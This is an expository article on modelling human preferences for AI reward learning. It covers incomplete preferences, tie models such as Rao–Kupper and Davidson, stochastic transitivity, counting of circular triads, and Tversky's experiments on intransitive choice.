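| Answer | Reader in a hurry | Reader who wants to understand |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 |
| A+ | 7 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 8 |

Now count one answer as better only if every score in the set U agrees:

$$A\succ B \ \text{ exactly when }\ u(A)>u(B)\ \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

A+ beats A on both scores. D beats both terse answers on one score and loses to both on the other, so the rule does not rank D against either of them. This relation is a strict partial order, so it is irreflexive and transitive but need not be connected.

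Conversely, every strict partial order on a finite set has such a representation, consisting of all the complete rankings that respect the stated preferences. If the rater has ranked neither A nor D above the other, adding A ≻ D can't create a cycle, because that would require a chain of stated preferences from D to A, and by transitivity she would then already prefer D. The same holds for adding D ≻ A. Some of the complete rankings therefore put A above D and others put D above A, so the only preferences they all share are the ones she stated. In the example there are three such rankings, with D first, second or last.

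Robert Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) kept a single score. If A ≻ B, A has the higher score, but a higher score doesn't imply a preference. Later theorems used several scores to recover the relation exactly. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) credits this approach to a 2002 paper by Efe Ok, and credits Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) with showing that the other axioms of utility theory can be kept. It adds that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves questioned completeness.

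A developer can't tell from a set of scores whether to train a language model towards A+ or D. If she averages the two columns, she gets a complete ranking again, with A at 4.5, A+ at 5.5 and D at 6. But D ranks first because she weighted the columns equally, not because the rater preferred it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to single reward functions partly because they leave no room for the gaps in people's preferences that come from plural, incommensurable values.

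### What a forced choice records

When a rater has to choose between two equally good answers, she may choose at random. The best-fitting score gap is then zero, which is correct. But if she breaks ties by length or some other irrelevant feature, the score will reward that feature. If one answer is slightly better but she can't see the difference and chooses at random, the score gap will be smaller than the true one.

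Incomparable answers create a bigger problem. Suppose the rater always picks A+ over A and tosses a coin whenever D is involved. One time in four she will pick A over D and D over A+, which forms a cycle with A+ over A even though her actual preferences don't contain one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes more generally that forced choices can make a fully rational person look less than rational, and concludes that current alignment methods are fundamentally flawed. The harm depends on how often raters meet incomparable pairs, which forced choices can't show.

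Forced choices between incomparable answers also distort the scores. Suppose the rater picks A+ over A 95 percent of the time and splits evenly on the other two pairs. With equally many verdicts on each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.66 for A+, 0 for D and −0.66 for A. These scores imply that A+ beats D 66 percent of the time and that D beats A just as often, although the rater has neither preference. They also underestimate A+'s win rate over A, at 79 percent instead of 95.

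Votes on Arena show a weaker version of this pattern for whole models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of their decisive votes, while the two models' results against the same other models implied 60.3 percent. Between versions of a single model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as Bradley–Terry scores predicted. They attribute this to near-copies differing in only a few details, so that the better one wins clearly, while comparisons between dissimilar models depend on taste. But differences in taste between voters could produce the same effect, and the researchers don't claim to have shown it for reward models, which score single answers.

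### Two formulas for ties

Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model give ties a probability of their own. The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, adds a threshold. A judge perceives the score gap with some random error and declares a tie if the perceived gap is too small, much as in a semiorder. With a parameter ν of at least 1,

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+\nu e^{r(B)}}.$$

The formula for B is the same with A and B exchanged, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The Davidson model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. With a parameter ν of at least 0,

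$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}+2\nu\sqrt{e^{r(A)}e^{r(B)}}}.$$

The formula for a tie has the same denominator, and its numerator is the last term of that denominator. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets ν to 3 in the Rao–Kupper model and to 1 in the Davidson model, so that two equally good answers tie half the time.

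With these values and scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, A wins with probability e/(e + 3), or 0.48, under the Rao–Kupper model. B wins with probability 0.11, and they tie with probability 0.42. Under the Davidson model, A wins with probability e/(e + 1 + 2√e), or 0.39. B wins with probability 0.14, and they tie with probability 0.47.

The effect of discarding ties depends on the model. In the Davidson model, the odds between A and B among decisive verdicts are e to 1, as in the Bradley–Terry model, so discarding ties does not distort the estimated gap. In the Rao–Kupper model, the odds rise to 4.35 to 1, because raters tend to declare a tie when the perceived gap is small. Arena has instead counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). On average, this has the same effect as forcing raters to choose, if they would split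 their ties evenly. The table shows the gap that a Bradley–Terry fit recovers when the true gap is 1.

| Treatment of ties | Rao–Kupper model is true | Davidson model is true |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Count as half a win each, or force a choice | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derived the general formula for a forced choice under the Rao–Kupper model. If Δ is the true gap, the fit recovers

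$$\hat\Delta=\Delta+\ln\frac{2\nu+(1+\nu^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The second term has the opposite sign to Δ, so the gap always shrinks, but never by more than ln((1 + ν²)/2ν), which is 0.51 for ν = 3. Small gaps shrink by about a quarter, and large gaps by a much smaller share. The order of the answers doesn't change, so this error matters only where training uses the sizes of the scores. The formula assumes that raters who see no difference choose either answer with equal probability. If they choose the better answer more than half the time, the gaps shrink less.

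Neither model distinguishes incomparable answers from equal ones. In both, a tie is most likely when the two answers have equal scores, so frequent ties between A and D bring their scores closer together.

### How often people choose a tie

Ties and "both are bad" votes make up about a third of the votes on Arena. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30 to 40 percent of votes were draws in three datasets from the site. Bakshi and colleagues found that the share was 35 percent when the two models were unrelated and 44 percent when they were versions of the same model.

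Other sources count the two kinds of vote separately. *RSI Arena* (2026) collected votes over four days, online and at the machine-learning conference COLM 2026. *DIAL* (2026), a study of model judges, lists the human verdicts in three public datasets. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) gives figures for people who compared written arguments on logic, rhetoric and dialectic.

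| Data | Comparisons | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RSI Arena* | 1,291 | 12% | 10% |
| Chatbot Arena sample in *DIAL* | 7,738 | 11% | 19% |
| MT-Bench in *DIAL* | 1,199 | 30% | none |
| PandaLM in *DIAL* | 945 | 11% | none |
| Written arguments | 13,952 | 14–18%, depending on the aspect | none |

A rater may clearly prefer one of two bad answers and still vote "both are bad", so this vote doesn't mean that the rater found them equal. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, model it as a verdict that even the better answer falls below an acceptable standard. Arena visitors became harder to satisfy over time, while their preferences between unchanged models stayed stable. In fourteen pairs of such models that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. Across all pairs of unchanged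 models, the extra "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes, while ties stayed level. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

Researchers disagree about whether ties show that two models are close in quality. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4 percent among pairs of Arena models with many votes, and 21.1 percent among closely matched pairs. Tang and colleagues found almost no connection between ties and the closeness of the models' ratings. In their data, ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. Part of the disagreement may come from how ties are defined, because a tie rate of 30 to 40 percent probably includes "both are bad" votes, which depend on the visitor's standard.

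Tang and colleagues also found that ignoring draws when updating the models' ratings improved predictions of later votes by a relative 0.5 to 3 percent. They conclude that draws mostly reflect the prompt rather than equally good models. This is a reason to give ties less weight in a leaderboard, but not in a reward model. If two chatbots both answer an easy question correctly, the tie may reveal little about which chatbot is better, but it shows that the answers are about equally good.

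### Reward models trained on ties

Many developers throw ties away. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this practice with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. When they added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scored version as the winner, the translations got worse, as did summaries in a similar test. When they labelled the pairs as ties and used the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula, the loss in quality disappeared. The tied pairs also kept the trained model closer to its starting point.

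Liu and colleagues had no human data with ties, so they asked two language models to mark ties in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons. Llama marked 847 pairs as ties and Qwen marked 3,553, so their standards were very different. Both marked far fewer ties than people do on Arena. Models trained with the Rao–Kupper formula beat those trained with ordinary DPO more often as the share of tied pairs grew. In a separate experiment on the original data, the researchers corrected for the shrinkage caused by forced choices, and a small model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 53 to 60 percent. This is weak evidence, because the uncorrected model was barely better than chance and nobody knows which of the original pairs the human raters would have called ties.

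Including ties has had mixed results outside text. In *Reward Lightning* (2026), on video generation, the plain Bradley–Terry loss often gave tied pairs sizeable score gaps, and a loss with ties brought those gaps close to zero. *SoliReward* (2025), also on video, applies its tie loss only to pairs of good samples and warns that wrongly labelling pairs as ties makes the reward model less able to distinguish between samples. In *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict how an environment will change, including ties made a small and inconsistent difference.

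Training on ties can also make a model rely less on irrelevant features. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) does this with pairs of equally good answers that differ in such a feature. A small, well-chosen set of pairs works about as well as a larger random one. The method depends on the two answers really being equally good. If raters tie the terse egg answer with the friendly one because they find neither better, the same training would train the model to disregard friendliness and thoroughness.

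## What transitivity means when judgements are noisy

A rater who picks A over B, B over C and C over A has produced a cycle, but one cycle is poor evidence that her preferences are intransitive. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model describes her exactly, and her scores put A above B and B above C. She picks A over B with probability 0.6, B over C with probability 0.6 and, as the scores then require, A over C with probability 0.692. If she judges each pair once, independently, she can produce two different cycles:

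- A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A, with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.308 = 0.111
- B ≻ A, C ≻ B, A ≻ C, with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.692 = 0.111

Together they occur 22 percent of the time. A rater who tosses a coin for every verdict produces a cycle 25 percent of the time, so telling the two raters apart by counting cycles would take well over a thousand independent triples. The earlier rater whose choice probabilities really are cyclic, at 0.6 for each pair, produces a cycle 28 percent of the time. That is only about 1.3 times as often as the rater with orderly scores, so a single cycle does little to distinguish them.

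Repeating the comparisons helps distinguish the orderly rater from the cyclic one. If each rater judges every pair 21 times and we keep the more frequent verdict, the orderly rater produces a cycle 5 percent of the time and the cyclic rater 57 percent. The coin-tosser still produces one 25 percent of the time, and more repetitions don't change that. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, warn that tests for intransitivity can produce very many false alarms in small samples when choice probabilities are close to one half.

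### Three versions for choice probabilities

Because single verdicts are so noisy, psychologists and economists state transitivity for choice probabilities. Label three answers so that P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least one half. The three usual versions set different minimums for P(A,C):

- Weak stochastic transitivity: P(A,C) is at least one half.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: P(A,C) is at least the smaller of P(A,B) and P(B,C).
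- Strong stochastic transitivity: P(A,C) is at least the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C).

Each version must hold for every triple of answers and every way of labelling them A, B and C that fits its condition. Strong transitivity implies moderate, and moderate implies weak. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) uses a slightly stricter version of moderate transitivity, in which P(A,C) must exceed the smaller of P(A,B) and P(B,C) unless all three probabilities are equal.

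Weak stochastic transitivity concerns only the direction of each preference, so a preference of 51 percent counts as much as one of 100 percent. If no probability is exactly one half, it holds exactly when the relation "is picked over the other answer more often than not" is a strict total order.

Scores can predict how often a rater picks each answer only if the choice probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose P(A,B), the probability that the rater picks A over B, depends only on the two scores, rising with the first and falling with the second. If A scores highest and C lowest, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. Conversely, Si explains that if all pairs have known probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, strong stochastic transitivity guarantees that such scores exist, though the formula connecting them with the probabilities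 need not be logistic.

A rater can violate the strong version because some pairs are harder to compare than others. Take the terse egg answer A, its slightly improved copy A+ and the long, friendly answer D. Suppose she picks A+ over A 95 percent of the time, A over D 55 percent and A+ over D 60 percent. Her preferences run A+, A, D, but 60 percent is far below the 95 percent that the strong version demands. It is above 55 percent, so the moderate version holds. The moderate utility model describes such a rater by dividing the score gap by a measure of difficulty:

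$$P(A,B)=F\left(\frac{u(A)-u(B)}{d(A,B)}\right)$$

Here u is the score and F is an increasing function with F(0) = ½ and F(−x) = 1 − F(x). The difficulty d behaves like a distance, so comparing A with C can't be harder than comparing A with B and B with C combined. This model is equivalent to the moderate version in Si's form, or to the weak version if the restriction on d is dropped. The Arena votes in which near-copies of a chatbot won more clearly than their scores predicted seem to fit this model, although differences between voters could also explain them.

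The version of transitivity that holds affects how accurately choice probabilities can be estimated from data. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that under the strong version, the best achievable error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows. Under the moderate and weak versions, no meaningful estimate is possible in the same setting, because these versions constrain the probabilities too little. Under the weak version, for example, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, P(A,C) can be anything from 0.5 to 1.

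### Transitive rankings that add up to a cycle

Even weak stochastic transitivity can fail when a rater's ranking is transitive at every moment. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, an adviser teaches next to the alumni centre (A) on Mondays, the library (B) on Wednesdays and the coffee shop (C) on Fridays. Three times a week, a student offers her a choice between two of these as a meeting place, and she always picks the closer one. Over time, she picks A over B in 20 of 30 cases, B over C in 20 of 30, and C over A in 20 of 30.

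Her rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, each a third of the time:

| Ranking, best first | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | A | B | A |
| BCA | B | B | C |
| CAB | A | C | C |
| Share | A: 2/3 | B: 2/3 | C: 2/3 |

P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(C,A) are all 2/3, so weak stochastic transitivity fails. One rater whose priorities shift between qualities such as brevity, thoroughness and tone could produce these numbers, and so could three raters who never change their minds.

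There is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. In any ranking, at most two of the statements A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A are true. If every verdict comes from some ranking, the three probabilities therefore add up to at most 2, however the rankings vary. Replacing P(C,A) with 1 − P(A,C) gives the triangle inequality:

$$P(A,B)+P(B,C)-P(A,C)\le 1$$

The adviser's choices reach the limit exactly, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A cycle in which each probability is 0.6 is also compatible with transitive rankings, but one in which each is 0.7 is not, because the left side is then 1.1.

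Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with a second adviser, who picks A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent and A over C 70 percent. His choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and look more sensible than hers, but no mixture of rankings can produce them. A mixture that puts A over B and B over C 90 percent of the time each must put A over C at least 80 percent of the time. As *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* also notes, satisfying either weak stochastic transitivity or the triangle inequality doesn't guarantee satisfying the other.

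The second adviser's preferences may also be transitive. He may always prefer A to B and B to C but make more mistakes when comparing A with C, because they differ in more ways. The mixture model does not allow for mistakes, since every verdict follows the rater's current ranking. Si allows for both changing tastes and difficult comparisons by mixing raters who each satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. For any such rater, at least one of P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(C,A) is no more than one half, so the sum is at most 2.5. A cycle in the pooled verdicts therefore rules out this explanation only if the three pooled probabilities average more than 0.83.

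Si's distinction matters for pooled data because the strong version can fail for two reasons. In a snack experiment that Si reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58 percent, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61 percent. The last comparison could be harder, or some people could prefer chocolate and others fruit. A mixture of fixed rankings reproduces all three percentages exactly, so we can explain the data without assuming that any comparison is difficult.

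For up to five answers, verdicts can come from a mixture of rankings exactly when the triangle inequality holds for every three answers, however they are labelled. Larger sets need further conditions. Si gives an example with seven answers in a row, where the earlier answer wins just over half the time against answers one or two places away and almost always against those further away. These probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of rankings can produce them. To make the close pairs nearly even, the mixture must include rankings that reverse them, and these reversals can't all happen often enough without also reversing some distant pair.

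### The product rule

The Bradley–Terry model demands more than any version of stochastic transitivity. Under the model, the odds of A over B are e raised to the power r(A) − r(B). When we multiply the odds around a loop, the scores cancel:

$$\frac{P(A,B)}{P(B,A)}\cdot\frac{P(B,C)}{P(C,B)}\cdot\frac{P(C,A)}{P(A,C)}=e^{r(A)-r(B)+r(B)-r(C)+r(C)-r(A)}=1$$

Multiplying both sides by the denominators gives the product rule:

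$$P(A,B)\,P(B,C)\,P(C,A)=P(B,A)\,P(C,B)\,P(A,C)$$

The product rule also guarantees that Bradley–Terry scores exist, provided no probability is 0 or 1. We can set r(C) to zero, r(A) to the log-odds of A over C, and r(B) to the log-odds of B over C. These scores fit both pairs that include C, and the product rule ensures that they also fit A against B. The rule is the earlier condition that log-odds sum to zero around a loop, written without logarithms. In a larger set where every pair has a known probability, checking every triple is enough.

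Each side of the rule is the probability of one of the two cycles when a rater judges every pair once, independently. The two sides are equal in the opening example, where both cycles had a probability of 0.111. Baldassi, Maccheroni and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision Processes*, call choice probabilities "transitive" when they obey this rule, because any remaining cycles are then due only to noise. This is much stricter than the ordinary meaning of the word. The earlier win rates of 60, 60 and 90 percent satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but one cycle has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 and the other 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144. An excess of one cycle over its reverse is therefore evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, but not by itself evidence of intransitive preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues criticise studies that use such an excess to show intransitivity.

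The table compares the conditions, where "triangle" means that the inequality holds for every labelling of the three answers.

| P(A,B) | P(B,C) | P(A,C) | Triangle | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
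| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.692 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A departure from the product rule has to be fairly large before it reverses a preference, so preferences can break the rule and still be transitive. Singh and Davidov, in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, split preferences into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic part that runs around a loop. They work with measured strengths of preference, but the same algebra applies to log-odds. Suppose scores alone would give log-odds of 0.5 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 1 for A over C, and a cyclic part adds c to the first two and subtracts c from the third. The Bradley–Terry model fails as soon as c is above zero. Strong stochastic transitivity holds until c passes 0.25, and weak stochastic transitivity holds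 until c passes 1, when C starts to beat A.

### Which kinds of noise guarantee transitivity

Not all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, though it is a common mistake to assume they do. In a random utility model, each answer's score varies randomly from moment to moment, and the rater picks the answer with the higher score at that moment. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which answer A's momentary score is r(A) plus noise from the bell-like Gumbel distribution.

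Strong stochastic transitivity does follow if the noise is independent and identically distributed, meaning that each answer's noise is drawn separately from the same distribution. The difference between two draws then has the same distribution for every pair of answers and is symmetric around zero, so P(A,B) is a single increasing function of the gap r(A) − r(B) and equals one half when the gap is zero. Among three answers, the gap between the best and the worst is at least as large as either of the other two gaps, so the best beats the worst at least as often as it beats the middle one, and at least as often as the middle one beats the worst.

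Without independence, the result can fail. The adviser's three rankings form a random utility model if the first option in each ranking gets a momentary score of 3, the second 2 and the third 1. Each option then scores 3, 2 or 1 equally often, so all three options have the same score distribution. But the scores aren't independent, because whenever A scores 3, B scores 2 and C scores 1.

Independent scores with different distributions can also produce a cycle. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate this with Efron's dice, a set of four dice with unusual numbers on their faces:

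| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 |

With Efron's four dice, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each with probability 2/3. A, B and C also form a cycle on their own, because C beats A with probability 5/9. Ratings of answers, like rolls of these dice, could differ in how much they vary. A rater may love a joke on some days and find it annoying on others, while her opinion of a plain instruction hardly changes.

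Unequal or correlated noise doesn't always produce cycles, though. If the noise is normally distributed, the answer with the higher average score wins more than half the time, whatever the correlations and variances, so weak stochastic transitivity holds. The moderate version holds too, since *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) lists probit, the model with normal noise, as a special case of the moderate utility model. The strong version can still fail, because closely related answers may share much of their noise, which would make them easier to compare.

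Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, write that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true under their definition, which requires independent and identically distributed noise, but not under the usual, wider one. Their tests reject strong stochastic transitivity in language models' choices, which rules out a single set of scores with such noise but not random utility models in general. The mixture of orderings they propose instead is itself a random utility model in the wider sense.

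### Counting cycles

When a rater has judged every pair once, researchers can't estimate her choice probabilities, but they can count her cycles. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced the standard method in 1940. They called a cycle of three items a circular triad. The count needs only the number of wins for each answer. In any triple without a cycle, exactly one answer beats the other two, and in a cycle none does. An answer with s wins beats both of the others in s(s − 1)/2 triples. Adding these up gives the number of triples without a cycle, so with n answers the number of circular triads is

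$$T=\binom{n}{3}-\sum_i\frac{s_i(s_i-1)}{2}$$

where the first term is the number of triples. The largest possible T is n(n² − 1)/24 for odd n and n(n² − 4)/24 for even n. The coefficient of consistence is

$$\zeta=1-\frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

which is 1 for a ranking and 0 for the most cyclic set of verdicts possible.

Suppose a rater's verdicts on five answers follow the ranking A, B, C, D, E, except that she picks E over A.

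| Answer | Beats | Wins | Triples in which it beats both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 3 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 | 3 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 1 |
| D | E | 1 | 0 |
| E | A | 1 | 0 |

Of the ten triples, seven have a clear winner and three are cycles, so T is 3. Each cycle consists of A, E and one of the answers between them. The maximum T for five answers is 5, so ζ is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

This low value comes from one reversed verdict. If the rater had reversed A and C instead, there would be one cycle and ζ would be 0.8. If she had reversed A and B, there would be no cycles, because the verdicts would form a different ranking. So we can't tell from the number of cycles how many verdicts would have to change to give a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues make the same point with 102 items, where a single reversal can create one cycle or a hundred.

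The chance level of ζ also depends on the number of answers. If every judgement is a coin toss, a quarter of all triples are cyclic on average, so five answers give an average of 2.5 cycles and a ζ of 0.5. The average ζ is 0.75 for three answers, 0.25 for ten and 0.14 for twenty. A ζ of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance for five answers, but well above it for twenty.

Beating the coin-toss level shows only that choices are not completely random. Some studies test only this. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, for example, tests whether fish choosing mates produce more transitive triples than the six in eight expected from coin tosses. A second benchmark is the number of cycles expected from a rater who has a real ranking but chooses noisily. If each of five ranked answers beats the next 60 percent of the time and the Bradley–Terry model holds, a rater produces 1.9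 cycles on average, not far below the 2.5 expected from coin tosses. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of language models' film preferences, uses both benchmarks, comparing the observed share of cyclic triples with the shares from coin tosses and from choices simulated with the fitted Bradley–Terry scores.

Researchers can also estimate ζ when a rater has judged only some of the pairs. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the share of cycles among complete triples, those with all three pairs judged, is an unbiased estimate of the overall share, provided the pairs are chosen at random and independently of the verdicts. But if a rater judges a random half of the pairs, only about one triple in eight is complete.

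A high ζ doesn't show that a rater would give the same ranking again. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a judge that draws a ranking at random in each session and answers every comparison from it. Its ζ is always 1, yet its rankings from different sessions are unrelated. ζ also depends on when a rater changes rankings. Someone who switches between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB never produces a cycle if she keeps one ranking for all three comparisons. If she draws a new one before each comparison, she produces a cycle a third of the time, more often than someone tossing a coin.

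## Whether individual people have intransitive preferences

A rater whose preferences are transitive can still give verdicts that form a cycle, through slips or changes of mind. A careful rater can also form a cycle by following a sensible rule for comparing two answers. Psychologists have argued since 1969 about how often people form cycles this way, mostly using evidence from choices between gambles.

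### Sensible rules that produce cycles

Suppose a rater has graded three answers from 0 to 10:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 9 |

If she adds up the grades, each answer gets 21 and she has no preference. If she picks the answer that wins on most criteria, her preferences form a cycle: A over B for accuracy and brevity, B over C for accuracy and clarity, and C over A for clarity and brevity. If she decides each pair by the criterion on which the two answers differ most, she gets the opposite cycle: B over A for clarity, A over C for accuracy, and C over B for brevity.

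A third rule is to start with the most important criterion but ignore small differences on it. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called this a lexicographic semiorder. His example is an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQs are more than 3 points apart, the employer picks the brighter one, and otherwise the more experienced one. A rater might treat accuracy in the same way, disregarding a difference of one point because she doesn't trust her own grading that far, and then picking the clearer answer. Take three other answers:

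| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 5 |

She picks A over B for its clarity because the two are one point apart on accuracy, and she picks B over C for the same reason. But she picks C over A because C is two points more accurate. If she had instead multiplied accuracy by some weight and added the three grades, she would never have produced a cycle. The order would be A, B, C for any weight below 4 and C, B, A for any weight above 4, and all three answers would tie at exactly 4.

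Tversky showed that rules of this kind belong to one family, which he called the additive difference model. The rater compares two answers on one criterion at a time, turns each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up:

$$A\succ B \ \text{ exactly when }\ \sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(A)-u_i(B)\big)>0$$

Here u_i(A) is A's grade on criterion i, and the function φ_i determines how much a difference in grades counts. A difference of the same size in B's favor counts just as much against A, so φ_i(−δ) = −φ_i(δ). In the first table, A beats B by 2 points on two criteria and loses by 4 on the third. With the same φ for every criterion, A wins if 2φ(2) is greater than φ(4), and B wins if it is smaller. The other two pairs have the same pattern of differences, so either inequality produces a cycle. The answers tie only if a difference of 4 counts exactly twice as much as a difference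 of 2.

Tversky proved that with three or more criteria, the additive difference model guarantees transitivity only if every φ_i is linear, meaning that doubling a difference always doubles its effect. The model then produces the same preferences as scoring each answer separately and comparing the scores. If any φ_i is nonlinear, some possible combinations of grades form a cycle. This can happen even if the rater considers every criterion in every comparison, though she may never see the answers that produce the cycle.

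### Tversky's gambles

Tversky looked for people who follow a lexicographic semiorder and built gambles that would expose them. Each gamble paid a fixed sum with some probability and otherwise nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

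The cards showed the payoffs as numbers but the probabilities only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to pick the higher payoff when the gambles were neighbours and the better chance of winning when they were far apart.

He first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates three times on each of the four neighbouring pairs and on a against e. Eight showed the expected pattern: they preferred the higher payoff in at least three neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a. He invited only these eight to the main experiment. They came once a week for five weeks and judged all ten pairs four times in each session, mixed with other gambles to make earlier choices harder to remember. Each student made 20 choices per pair and could not declare a tie.

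In Tversky's experiment, six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that the relation "chosen more than half the time" contain no cycle. One of them chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, but e over a 85 percent. By Tversky's test, the violation was significant for five of the six. All the violations ran in the direction he had predicted, whereas random choices should have produced both directions equally often. Another student described the rule almost exactly, as taking the higher payoff when the difference was small and the better chance when it was big, but when asked, didn't think this might lead to intransitivity.

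The second experiment is closer to judging answers, because the options had three qualities and nobody could calculate their value. Thirty-six students chose between college applicants with percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. The more intelligent applicants always ranked lower on the other two qualities. Fifteen students passed a similar screening, and Tversky then built profiles to fit each one's apparent threshold. In the test, 31 percent of their triples were cyclic, compared with 20 percent expected from noisy but transitive choices and 30 percent from a lexicographic semiorder. None of the students noticed the cycles. One who saw the record at first blamed a mistake but then called the rule "a reasonable way to make choices". Students were told in the instructions that intellectual ability would naturally matter most and that the scores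 might not be perfectly reliable, which may have encouraged this rule.

Tversky screened his subjects because he wanted to know whether cycles of intransitive choices could be produced reliably. He did not claim that people are generally intransitive. Screening doesn't make a selected student's later choices any less intransitive, but the six-out-of-eight result can't be used to estimate how common intransitivity is among people in general.

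### Rankings that change from choice to choice

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that Tversky's data establish intransitive preferences for at most one student, and possibly none. They point out that weak stochastic transitivity can fail even if every choice follows a transitive ranking, because the ranking may change between choices. They also object that Tversky compared his test statistic with the standard chi-square distribution, which doesn't apply to hypotheses made of inequalities. Suppose the hypothesis is that someone picks A at least half the time, and the true probability is exactly one half. About half of all samples then satisfy the hypothesis and give a statistic of zero, which the standard distribution doesn't allow for. Iverson and Falmagne corrected the analysis in 1985 and found only one of Tversky's violations significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600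 citations of Tversky over 20 years, and fewer than 25 of the correction.

They also object to forced choices. If participants can't report a tie, the researcher can only test whether their preferences form a complete ranking without ties, which is a stronger requirement than transitivity. Five gambles have 120 possible rankings but more than a thousand times as many transitive relations, since a transitive relation may leave pairs tied or unranked. A person whose choices don't fit a ranking may therefore still have transitive preferences, with no preference between some of the gambles.

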